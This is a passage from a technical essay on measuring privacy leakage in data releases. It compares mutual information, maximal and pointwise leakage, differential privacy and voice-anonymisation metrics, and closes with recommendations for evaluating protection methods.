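I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;S) + H(Y|S).

This holds because Z contains at least as much information about Y and S together as about Y alone. The information about both equals I(Z;S) + I(Z;Y|S), and the second term cannot exceed H(Y|S), the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known.

Because H(Y|S) = H(Y) − I(S;Y), the same limit can be written as

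H(Y|Z) ≥ I(S;Y) − I(S;Z).

The uncertainty that remains about the task label is at least as large as the information the label contains about the secret, minus the leak the developer allows. If the label and the secret are independent, like digit and gender in AudioMNIST, this limit doesn't require the task to give up anything. PASS still made the digits slightly harder to recognise in that dataset.

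Chen and colleagues extend the result to several tasks. Their theorem sets an upper limit on the sum of the task information, with a correction called total correlation, because the sum counts information shared between tasks more than once. In the second form, the remaining uncertainties about all the labels add up to at least I(S;Y₁,…,Yₙ) − I(S;Z).

A developer can calculate the unavoidable loss of task information before training anything. For example, a speaker's identity in AudioMNIST determines their gender, so a release that hides gender completely must lose at least 0.72 of the 5.91 bits that identify one speaker among 60. Hiding more attributes that depend on identity increases the loss, and PASS's results follow that pattern. The table gives normalised accuracy gains.

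| Attributes to hide | Speaker identity | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.3% | 92.0% |
| Gender and accent | 61.9% | 93.4% |
| Gender, accent and age | 40.0% | 95.8% |
| Gender, accent, age and identity | 0.0% | 99.5% |

The digit became easier to recognise as the list grew, probably because PASS had fewer other attributes to preserve. In the third row, the gain for age was still 30.7%, so PASS lost some protection as well as some usefulness.

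### When secret and label agree 80% of the time

The two evenly split facts that agree for 80% of people show what the trade-off means for accuracy. Releasing Y itself gives 100% accuracy on the task and 80% on the secret. To hide S completely, the device can use this rule:

- If Y differs from S, release Y.
- If Y equals S, release Y with probability 1/4 and a blank otherwise.

Out of 100 people, the releases are as follows.

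| | "Yes" | "No" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S is "yes" | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| S is "no" | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The rows are identical, so the release is independent of S and an attacker guessing S is right 50% of the time. The service learns Y for 40 people and can only guess for the other 60, who are split evenly between the two labels. Its accuracy is 40% + 30% = 70%.

No release that hides S completely can do better. Anyone who can predict Y can use the same prediction for S, and it will be right unless the prediction of Y was wrong or the two facts differ. If A_Y and A_S are the best possible accuracies for Y and S, then

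A_S ≥ A_Y − 0.2.

When A_S is 50%, A_Y is at most 70%. The same inequality applies at every level between full disclosure and full protection, where each additional point of task accuracy means giving up one point of protection.

| Release | Task accuracy | Secret accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Y for everyone | 100% | 80% |
| Y for a random half of people, the rule above for the rest | 85% | 65% |
| The rule above for everyone | 70% | 50% |
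| Y, reversed 30% of the time | 70% | 62% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |

Adding noise to Y without using S also lowers task accuracy to 70%, but the attacker still guesses S with 62% accuracy. A device with access only to Y can't hide S completely unless it gives up the task, because any release that depends on Y also depends on S.

In general, a useful release that is independent of S exists exactly when some change to the distribution of X would alter the distribution of Y but not that of S. Zhong and colleagues give a condition of this kind in terms of matrices. They also note that, without a limit on I(X;Z), finding the best such release is a linear programme, for which efficient methods exist. However, the programme can become very large when X has many values.

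The rule's release contains 0.4 bits about Y, although the information limit allows 0.72. The missing 0.32 bits are what the release reveals about S to someone who already knows Y. If the release is blank, that person knows that S equals Y. A service that later learns the true label, perhaps from a purchase or a diagnosis, could work out the secret of 60% of its users with certainty.

### A bound for one chosen secret

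Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, derive a similar limit on accuracy for any task and secret with two values each. Let Err₀ and Err₁ be the task classifier's error rates among people with S = 0 and S = 1, and let ADV be the optimal attacker's advantage, which equals the total variation distance between the two groups' releases. Let J be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of Y, meaning the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. If ADV is at most J, then

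Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√J − √ADV)².

The proof uses the square root of J, which behaves like a distance. The distance between the two groups' true labels is therefore at most the sum of three distances: from the first group's labels to its predictions, from those predictions to the second group's predictions, and from the second group's predictions to its labels. Small error rates keep the first and third distances small. The data processing inequality limits the second to at most the distance between the groups' releases.

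In the 80% example, J is 0.278 bits. With no leak, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.139, so the average accuracy is at most 93%. This is correct but far above the true maximum of 70%. A simpler argument gives the exact answer. The share of people with the label "yes" differs by 60 points between the groups, while the share for whom the classifier predicts "yes" can differ by no more than ADV. Errors have to make up the difference, so

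Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ 0.6 − ADV.

With no leak, the error rates add up to at least 0.6, for an average accuracy of at most 70%.

Neither bound depends on how common the secret is, as Zhao and colleagues emphasise for theirs. By contrast, I(S;Y) is close to zero for any rare secret, even one that strongly affects the label. But Zhao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker has no information besides the release and can use any classifier, so a developer can't substitute the advantage of one trained attacker for ADV.

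Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on census records and face images, repeating each experiment ten times. No method was best at both hiding the attribute and preserving task accuracy, and those that lost little accuracy generally hid the attribute less well. Methods that add noise for differential privacy lost much more task accuracy than the others.

The paper also reports a minimum error rate for any attacker, calculated from H(S|Z). But it estimates H(S|Z) with the log loss of the best attacker in its experiments, which may be well above the true value. The reported minimum can therefore be too high, and a better attacker might have a lower error rate.

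### Fundamental leakage and least privilege

A service provider could misuse a release to infer attributes that the developer didn't think to hide. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, therefore ask whether a release can be useful for a task and reveal nothing else. They adapt Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 computer security rule that every program should have only the privileges it needs for its job.

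A provider that needs the task label can also infer whatever the label implies. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage and measure it as the accuracy of an optimal attacker who guesses S from Y alone, which is 80% in the example. In LFWA+, a collection of face photographs, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so someone who lets a service rate their attractiveness also reveals something about their gender.

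A release satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

(accuracy from Z and Y) / (accuracy from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ.

With γ = 0, the release reveals nothing beyond the label Y, but it may still expose a secret S because the principle permits all the fundamental leakage. In the 80% example, releasing Y satisfies the principle and lets an attacker guess S with 80% accuracy. The rule with the blanks hides S but violates the principle, since a blank gives extra information to anyone who knows Y. No useful release can both satisfy the principle and hide S in this example, because with γ = 0 it could depend only on Y, and it would then also depend on S.

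Stadler and colleagues prove that the principle conflicts with usefulness when every input could have any of the labels. They measure usefulness by either I(Y;Z) or the logarithm of the ratio of task accuracy to chance accuracy. If either measure exceeds γ, at least one attribute leaks more than γ beyond the fundamental leakage, so the release violates the principle for that γ.

The proof starts from the smallest γ that a release satisfies, which is a conditional form of maximal leakage:

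γ = log₂ max_y Σ_z max_x P(z|x),

where x ranges over the inputs that could have the label y. If every input could have every label, knowing y rules out no inputs. The condition then makes no difference, and γ equals the ordinary maximal leakage from X to Z. That is always at least as large as the release's usefulness for Y.

The attribute that leaks may be of no interest to anyone, so the theorem doesn't imply that gender, health or any other attribute people care about must leak. Suppose X is an evenly split bit, the label Y equals X for 99% of people, and the release is X itself. The release raises task accuracy from 50% to 99%, a usefulness of 0.99 bits. Suppose also that each person has a private number, which is drawn at random from 1 to 99 if their X and Y agree and is 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows only Y can guess a person's number correctly 1% of the time. An attacker who also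 sees X can identify everyone with the number 0 and guesses correctly for one in 99 of the others, so is right 2% of the time. This doubling is a leak of 1 bit, as the theorem requires.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption about labels. If X and Y disagreed for only one person in a million, the same construction would still leak 1 bit, and the attacker's accuracy would rise from one in a million to two in a million. If they never disagreed, releasing X would satisfy the principle with γ = 0. More generally, if Y is a function of X, the device can calculate Y and release it alone. Chen and colleagues assume this about their tasks, and it is plausible for a spoken digit. Stadler and colleagues argue that uncertainty is realistic for subjective labels such as "smiling" and for labels that people sometimes assign incorrectly.

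A developer could also define the label as the output of a classifier running on the person's device. If that classifier is deterministic, its output is a function of X, so releasing it alone satisfies the principle. However, the output may differ from the true label, and a provider who learns both could infer more from the two together than from the true label alone.

The experiments on LFWA+ show that familiar attributes leak too. Stadler and colleagues chose 12 attributes that they expected to have uncertain labels, used each in turn as the task, and measured how much the network's last layer leaked about the others. They averaged the results over five repetitions. The attacker had about a fifth of the 13,143 photographs, with their labels, and trained one classifier on both the releases and the task labels. A second attacker used only the task label, to measure the fundamental leakage.

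For every task, the release improved guesses about at least one other attribute by a larger factor than it improved predictions of the task label. A network trained to recognise smiling, for instance, helped the attacker infer whether a person was white. Stadler and colleagues then used adversarial training to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. This reduced that attribute's leakage but increased another's, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. Even after this training, guesses about some attribute still improved by a larger factor than predictions of the task label for every task.

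Comparing gains this way can make a release look worse than it is. If 90% of photographs have the same task label, even perfect predictions improve on chance by only 0.15 bits, while an evenly split secret can gain up to 1 bit. The whack-a-mole result avoids this problem because it compares the same attribute's leakage before and after protection. A developer who reports that gender is hidden should therefore also test other attributes, including some the method was not trained to hide.

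### Leak or general knowledge?

A correct guess about a person may not depend on the release. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) examines this problem for trained models. Imputation means filling in a missing value from other known facts and general statistics. For example, an attacker who knows a patient's age, diagnosis and hospital charges may be able to guess their ethnicity without using a model trained on that patient's record.

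Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with several attacks that query a model, two of which appear here. The attack by Mehnaz and colleagues uses only the model's answers, and the combined attack multiplies imputed probabilities by the model's confidence.

| Sensitive attribute | Most common value | Imputation | Mehnaz and colleagues | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, census | 52% | 59% | 63% | 64% |
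| Race, census | 78% | 82% | 6% | 83% |
| Gender, hospital | 62% | 66% | 59% | 68% |
| Ethnicity, hospital | 72% | 72% | 60% | 74% |

In three of the four cases, the combined attack was at most two points better than imputation. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that such attacks succeed mainly through imputation. The five-point difference for gender in the census data may not come from the model's training records, because the attack also used each person's income category, which does not appear in the paper's formula for imputation.

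The model helped attackers more when they had few records of their own. In another test, attackers picked the 100 patients they considered most likely to be Hispanic from a group of hospital patients that was 28% Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 were Hispanic.

| Attacker's own records | Imputation | With queries to the model | With access to the model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
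| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the model, but one with 50 records and access to its neurons guessed correctly about twice as often as imputation did. Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk was the same for people whose records were not in the training data. The attacker had mostly learned from the model how ethnicity relates to other facts in this population.

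Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, object that imputation is an unrealistically strong baseline, because real attackers rarely have records that match the training data. They also argue that averages hide groups for which attacks work well. When they built training sets with stronger correlations between the sensitive attribute and the model's task label, attacks that queried the model improved, but imputation did not, because its records came from the original data. They showed how an attacker without any records can use the model's confidence to find the most vulnerable groups.

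How much a mismatch weakens imputation depends on the data. When Jayaraman and Evans gave imputation 5,000 records from the smallest hospitals instead of a random sample, the number of correct picks fell from 62 to 44. In the census data, the number of correct picks for people of Asian race stayed near 90 even when the records came from unrepresentative regions. Kabir and colleagues show that a model can reveal patterns specific to its training data, but these patterns come from many people's records, so they do not show that any one person's record leaked.

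Whether an inference counts as a leak depends on what the attacker could have inferred without the release. Suppose 10% of adults have a condition, but 60% of adults who take a particular medicine have it. An attacker wants to know whether Ana has the condition. If the attacker already knows that Ana takes the medicine and that 60% of adults who take it have the condition, they can put her probability at 60% without any release, so that estimate is not a leak.

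Suppose instead that Ana's phone sends data to a service, and the attacker learns from it that she takes the medicine. The link to the condition is still general knowledge, but the attacker could not have used it to single her out without the release. The release raises the attacker's estimate from 10% to 60%, so this is a leak from her data. A fair test therefore gives the attacker the same statistics and the same prior facts K with and without the release, as I(S;Z|K) does. Fundamental leakage counts as a leak by this test if the provider would not otherwise know the label, but the developer can't prevent it while still providing the label.

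In a third case, a hospital publishes a model that reveals the link for the first time. An attacker who knew about Ana's medicine can now raise their estimate to 60%, even if she has never been a patient there. As in the example of Terry Gross's height, none of her own data has leaked. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry for the view that such discoveries are science and not a violation of privacy, and Graham Cormode for the view that they are a privacy risk if they make inferences about individuals more accurate. McSherry's view suits a patient deciding whether to contribute a record, but a hospital deciding whether to publish the model also has to consider Cormode's, because the harm to Ana is the same wherever the statistics came from.

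European guidance on anonymisation does not clearly account for what an attacker could already infer. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) examines Opinion 05/2014, which defines inference as the possibility to "deduce, with significant probability, the value of an attribute" from other attributes. Read literally, this would include the guess about Ana even if the attacker could have made it before any release. The paper traces the idea to the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 work on disclosure. It says later definitions, based on work by Duncan and Lambert, let an attacker learn a "small" amount about a person from the release. Applying them requires estimating what the attacker could infer beforehand.

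## What target could replace chance accuracy?

A better target has to count leaks that don't change the attacker's best guess. The height app, which reports 62.5% of men and no women as tall, is a good test case. When 20% of its users are women, min-entropy leakage is 0, even though every report of "tall" proves that the user is male.

### Maximal leakage

The maximal leakage from S to Z is

L(S→Z) = log₂ Σ_z max_s P(z|s).

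As noted earlier, this sum is the largest possible ratio of accuracy to chance accuracy over all priors. Issa and colleagues showed that it also limits how much a release helps an attacker guess facts other than the secret S. Suppose the attacker wants to guess some fact U, which may be S, part of S, or something only statistically related to S. If the release depends on U only through S, seeing the release cannot multiply the probability of a correct guess by more than this sum. This limit holds for every such U, so the developer doesn't need to know which fact the attacker wants to guess.

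The proof starts from the joint probability of a fact u and a release z:

P(u,z) = Σ_s P(s) · P(u|s) · P(z|s).

Replacing each P(z|s) by the largest one for that release can only increase the total. What remains of the sum is then P(u), so P(u,z) is at most P(u) · max_s P(z|s). Choosing the best u for each release and adding up the results gives

accuracy on U ≤ chance accuracy on U × Σ_z max_s P(z|s).

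Issa and colleagues also construct a fact that reaches this limit, by splitting the common values of the secret into pieces as rare as the rarest value. For the height app, suppose a sports club puts each man at random into one of four equally large teams and all the women into a fifth. Each team contains 20% of the users, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. With the reports, the attacker names the women's team for short users and any men's team for tall ones, and is right for 20% + 12.5% = 32.5% of users. That is 1.625 times the blind-guess rate, or log₂ 1.625 = 0.70 bits. The reports therefore help an attacker guess a user's team, even though they don't help with gender.

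A small maximal leakage is therefore a strong guarantee. At 0.1 bits, the release can make a guess about any such fact at most 7.2% more likely to be right, and can raise accuracy by at most 6.7 percentage points. Issa and colleagues prove that the limit stays the same if the attacker has several guesses, accepts an approximate answer, or decides what to guess only after seeing the release. To calculate maximal leakage, the developer needs to know which values are possible but not how common they are.

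A developer could go further and replace S with the whole recording X, which would cover every fact about the person. But as with mutual information, a release that identifies one of ten spoken digits cannot then score below 3.32 bits, however well it hides gender, so small values are realistic only for chosen attributes.

The measure also averages over releases, so an app that discloses the gender of one random user in a hundred scores only log₂ 1.01 = 0.014 bits. Issa and colleagues accept this because they assume the designer tolerates a revealing event if it is rare enough.

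### The leak from a single release

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, argue that such tolerance may be unacceptable in healthcare. They score each release separately:

ℓ(S→z) = log₂ max_s P(s|z)/P(s).

This score is the largest factor by which the release z raises the probability of any private value s. By Bayes' rule, it equals the largest P(z|s) divided by P(z), the form that *A Tight Context-aware Privacy Bound for Histogram Publication* (2025) uses. The score bounds the same guesses as maximal leakage, but for an attacker who has seen this particular release.

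Saeidian and colleagues compare two releases of a secret with three equally common values, such as low, middle and high income. The first is the even release from the income survey, which is right two thirds of the time. The second sends code 1 for every low earner, code 1 or 2 for middle earners, and code 2 or 3 for high earners, with equal probability where there are two options. Both releases have a maximal leakage of 1 bit, but code 3 in the second proves that a person has a high income. Pointwise leakage is 1 bit for every report in the first release, and 1, 0.58 and 1.58 bits for codes 1, 2 and 3 in the second.

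A developer can limit the pointwise leakage of every release, or of all releases except a fraction δ. The second guarantee can fail if outputs are merged, because combining a rare, revealing output with another just under the limit can create a single output that exceeds the limit and occurs in more than a fraction δ of releases. Saeidian and colleagues therefore define a stricter version that must still hold after any such processing. Limiting the average of 2^ℓ is equivalent to limiting maximal leakage. In the height app, "short" doubles the probability of "female" and "tall" multiplies the probability of "male" by 1.25. Each report goes to half the users, so the average factor is 1.625.

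*Persuasive Privacy* (2026) likewise rejects averaging and limits how often the attacker's improvement is large.

### Limits on likelihood ratios

Local differential privacy compares the values of the secret directly. It requires

P(z|s) ≤ e^ε · P(z|s′)

for every release z and every pair of values s and s′. The usual definition compares whole inputs, but a developer can apply it to one attribute. Any mechanism that meets the condition for whole inputs also meets it for the attribute, because P(z|s) is an average over the people who have the value s.

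Randomised response meets the condition for a yes-or-no attribute. The health app that reports the true answer 75% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Laud and Pankova (2019), in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing*, translate ε into a change of belief. If the prior probability of a value is p, its posterior is at most

1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − p)/p).

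A developer can also start from the largest acceptable change in an attacker's estimate, d, and calculate ε from it. Laud and Pankova find that a prior of (1 − d)/2 is the easiest to shift by d, which for a yes-or-no attribute gives ε = 2 ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)). To keep every attacker's estimate within 10 percentage points of their prior, ε must not exceed 0.40. Randomised response can then report the true value only about 60% of the time.

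Chatzikokolakis and colleagues compare local differential privacy with Bayes security using two games. In both, the attacker chooses the two values that are easiest to tell apart. For Bayes security the attacker must work with whatever release comes up, while for local differential privacy the attacker also chooses the release. A given ε guarantees a Bayes security of at least 2/(1 + e^ε), and randomised response has exactly this minimum. But Bayes security does not guarantee a finite ε, because none exists if even one release, however rare, is possible for one value and impossible for another. The height app has no finite ε because women never receive the report "tall".

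### Why the measures disagree

The next table compares three ways of releasing gender when 20% of users are women: the height app, randomised response that is true 75% of the time, and full disclosure for one user in a hundred.

| Measure | Height app | Randomised response | Disclosure for 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal accuracy (chance is 80%) | 80% | 80% | 80.2% |
| Min-entropy leakage | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.004 bits |
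| Mutual information | 0.236 bits | 0.123 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Maximal leakage | 0.70 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.014 bits |
| Bayes security (1 is safest) | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Largest pointwise leakage | 1 bit | 1.10 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Differential-privacy parameter ε | infinite | 1.10 | infinite |

Disclosing the private attribute of one user in a hundred looks safest by mutual information, maximal leakage and Bayes security, which average over releases. It looks worst by pointwise leakage, because telling the attacker that a particular user is a woman makes the probability they assign to that five times higher.

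Pointwise leakage measures the factor by which a release raises a probability, and ignores decreases. In the height app, "tall" therefore scores only 0.32 bits although it settles the user's gender, while "short" scores 1 bit although "male" remains the better guess. "Tall" raises the probability of "male" from 80% to 100%, the maximum, and "short" raises the probability of "female" from 20% to 40%. If only 20% of users were men, the same report of "tall" would score 2.32 bits.

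The report "tall" also lowers the probability of "female" from 20% to zero. Pointwise leakage ignores this fall, but it matters to an attacker who can keep guessing. Suppose all the men share one access code, while each woman has one of 1,000 equally common codes. An attacker who tries the men's code first needs about 101 attempts on average without a report, but only one after "tall". This reduction grows without limit as the number of women's codes increases. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (Kurri, Managoli and Prabhakaran, 2024) proves that the largest such reduction, over all facts related to the secret, equals the largest ratio of prior to posterior. This ratio is infinite whenever a release rules out a value.

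Local information privacy limits the ratio in both directions. *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* also describes an asymmetric version, which sets separate limits for increases and decreases.

Pointwise maximal leakage and local differential privacy agree when the developer does not rely on a particular prior. Issa and colleagues show that the ε in local differential privacy is the logarithm of the largest improvement in guessing over all releases and all priors. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) accordingly treats pointwise maximal leakage as a generalisation of local differential privacy.

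Some leakage measures include others as special cases. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (Makur and Singh, 2025) describes a measure that ranges from mutual information to maximal leakage as a parameter is adjusted, and a two-parameter version that also includes local differential privacy. The paper's own theorems bound the maximal leakage of data that passes through a network of processing steps.

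Gonze and colleagues explain why ε alone is not enough to compare two mechanisms. ε limits every leak, including the leak from the worst single release, but average leaks below that limit can differ widely. For example, if the 75% randomised response sent a blank to half the users, ε would still be 1.10, but the attacker's accuracy on a balanced attribute would fall from 75% to 62.5%.

For a secret with two values, Gonze and colleagues compare releases more completely by plotting the lowest possible share of missed women against the share of men wrongly labelled "female". One release is at least as safe as another for every prior and every average-case attacker exactly when its curve never lies below the other's. The curves for the height app and randomised response cross, so neither release is safer for every attacker, and no single number can rank them for all purposes. An attacker willing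 to mislabel 25% of men can find 75% of the women from randomised response, but only 67% from the height app. An attacker who must find every woman would mislabel 37.5% of men with the height app and all of them with randomised response.

### Zero evidence in voice privacy

Researchers in voice privacy have borrowed a likelihood-ratio target from forensic science. A forensic expert reports how strongly a recording supports one proposition over another and leaves the prior to the court. In *The Privacy ZEBRA*, Nautsch, Patino and colleagues (2020) give the attacker the court's role. Their ideal is "zero evidence", a likelihood ratio of 1 for every recording, which leaves any prior unchanged. Evidence against a proposition counts as much as evidence for it, so a recording that lets the attacker rule out "female" also counts as leakage.

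Nautsch and colleagues' first metric is the average disclosure in bits. For well-calibrated scores, it is the mutual information averaged over all priors from 0 to 1, equally weighted. It ranges from 0 to 0.721 bits, and the height app would score about 0.30. Their second metric is the strongest evidence in any single test, which they sort into categories adapted from forensic guidelines, ranging from likelihood ratios below 10 to ratios of a million or more.

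Two methods of hiding a speaker's identity were tested on recordings of women reading audiobooks. The two propositions were that a pair of recordings came from the same speaker and that the pair came from different speakers.

| Recordings | Average disclosure | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.58 bits | about 9,500 |
| Shifted resonances of the voice | 0.36 bits | about 3,800 |
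| Replaced speaker features | 0.11 bits | about 190 |

Replacing the speaker features cut the average disclosure by four fifths, but all three rows fall in the same worst-case category, which covers ratios from 100 to 10,000. The largest ratio is also hard to estimate. Nautsch and colleagues add two artificial scores to keep the estimate finite, so a small test cannot produce a very large ratio even if the true one is infinite.

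A classifier output of 50% for a speaker's sex does not necessarily mean that the voice features carry no evidence of it. *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation* (2020) rebuilt a voice's numerical features after setting the probability of "female" to 0.5, but acknowledged that this did not necessarily make the likelihood ratio 1, the value that indicates no evidence either way. In *A bridge between features and evidence for binary attribute-driven perfect privacy*, Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2021) instead trained a reversible network that gathers the evidence about sex into one component, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. They then set this component to zero and converted the result back into voice features.

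In *Hiding speaker's sex in speech using zero-evidence speaker representation*, Noé, Miao and colleagues (2022) extended the method to audible speech and moved each speaker's pitch to a neutral target. They trained a new classifier on the altered recordings. The table gives the classifier's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where it mislabels women and men equally often) and the error rate of a speech recogniser.

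| Recordings | Equal error rate for sex | Average disclosure | Words misrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.7% | 0.578 bits | 4.0% |
| Only pitch altered | 4.4% | 0.542 bits | 4.4% |
| Same speaker features for everyone | 20.6% | 0.233 bits | 4.9% |
| Zero-evidence method | 24.1% | 0.200 bits | 4.8% |

The method removed about two thirds of the disclosure with little harm to speech recognition, but the remaining 0.200 bits is far from zero. An attacker trained only on original speech had obtained 0.128 bits, so retraining the attacker revealed more disclosure here too. Setting the ratio to zero inside the network guarantees zero evidence only if the network models voices perfectly and no other feature carries the attribute into the audio.

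The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring competition in speaker anonymisation, still uses the equal error rate as its main privacy metric. Nautsch and colleagues object that this rate corresponds to the worst decision policy an attacker could adopt, so it overstates protection. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that the rate hides speakers who remain easy to identify and suggests that future editions could adopt metrics for the most exposed recordings.

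One candidate is similarity rank disclosure, which Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) tested in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*. It compares each anonymised recording with references from 40 speakers and records where the true speaker ranks. If nothing leaked, every rank would be equally common. The metric measures in bits how far the results depart from this, both on average and for the most revealing rank. For six of the seven anonymisation systems tested, features that capture rhythm and speaking style put the true speaker first more often than standard speaker features did. Standard features did better on unaltered speech, so the attack that works best on original recordings may not be the best test of anonymised ones.

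### What the stronger targets cost

Worst-case limits can make a release useless if the developer applies them too broadly. If a device applies local differential privacy with ε = 1 to an entire recording of a spoken digit, and the ten digits are equally common, no service could recognise more than e/(e + 9) = 23% of them. Matching PASS's 96.7% accuracy would require an ε of about 5.6. Applying the same limit to gender alone need not reduce digit accuracy in AudioMNIST, where digit and gender are independent, but it would leave accent and age unprotected.

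When the label and the secret are correlated, limiting leakage of even one attribute can reduce task accuracy. If the two agree for 80% of people and both are evenly split, releasing the label itself gives a likelihood ratio of 4, or an ε of 1.39. Lowering ε to 0.40 limits the attacker to 60% accuracy. Task accuracy can be at most 20 points higher than the attacker's, so it falls from 100% to 80% or less.

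Developers often respond by choosing a weak limit. Saeidian and colleagues cite a finding that Apple's system used a small ε for each item of data but could reach a total of 16 per day. That total permits a likelihood ratio of almost nine million, enough to raise an attacker's confidence in a guess from 1% to over 99.99%. The formal guarantee therefore provides very little protection for a day's data taken together.

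Limiting pointwise leakage can preserve more utility than local differential privacy because it takes the prior into account and allows some values to be ruled out. In *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Song and Oechtering (2026) use this flexibility to give zero probability to outputs that would be nearly useless for a particular input. Local differential privacy forbids this unless the output is impossible for every input. But the developer has to know the prior to limit pointwise leakage. Saeidian and colleagues argue that priors are often public, as with population density maps for location data. An attacker with better information about one person may still learn more than the stated limit.

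Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue that a measure tied to a known threat is often the better choice. Differential privacy protects against attackers with almost any goal, but the researchers consider the loss of performance severe in applications such as hiding web traffic patterns. Bayes security also gives a simple rule for repeated releases: if two releases with independent noise each have a Bayes security of 0.9, together they have at least 0.81. Developers can estimate Bayes security from data, unlike the ε of differential privacy.

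The argument for limiting average accuracy is persuasive for an advertiser who makes one guess about each of many customers, because the average success rate determines the harm. It is much weaker for a clinic, because a low average does not protect the few patients whose condition a release fully discloses. Where exposing anyone is unacceptable, the developer needs a limit on what every release can disclose, and a mechanism simple enough to prove that the limit holds.

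### What an evaluation should report

Developers of learned protection methods usually don't know P(z|s), so they can't calculate these targets exactly. They can still publish enough for readers to notice a leak that accuracy hides:

- The results of several fresh attackers, trained on the finished releases. At least one should use a kind of classifier or feature that played no part in developing the protection, and the strongest result should be the headline.
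- Chance accuracy on the same test set, together with the share of each value.
- Log loss and a balanced metric next to accuracy, since either could expose a leak like the height app's.
- Confidence intervals that treat people, not recordings, as the independent cases. A claim that accuracy is close to chance also needs a largest acceptable value, chosen before the test.
- The largest posterior shift. The developer can group new releases by the attacker's score and count how many people in each group have the attribute, after fixing the groups on separate data so as not to pick out a lucky extreme. The counts need intervals too: in the height app, a group of 100 tall users without a single woman is compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.
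- Task performance on the same releases at the same privacy setting, with unaltered data and an empty release for comparison.
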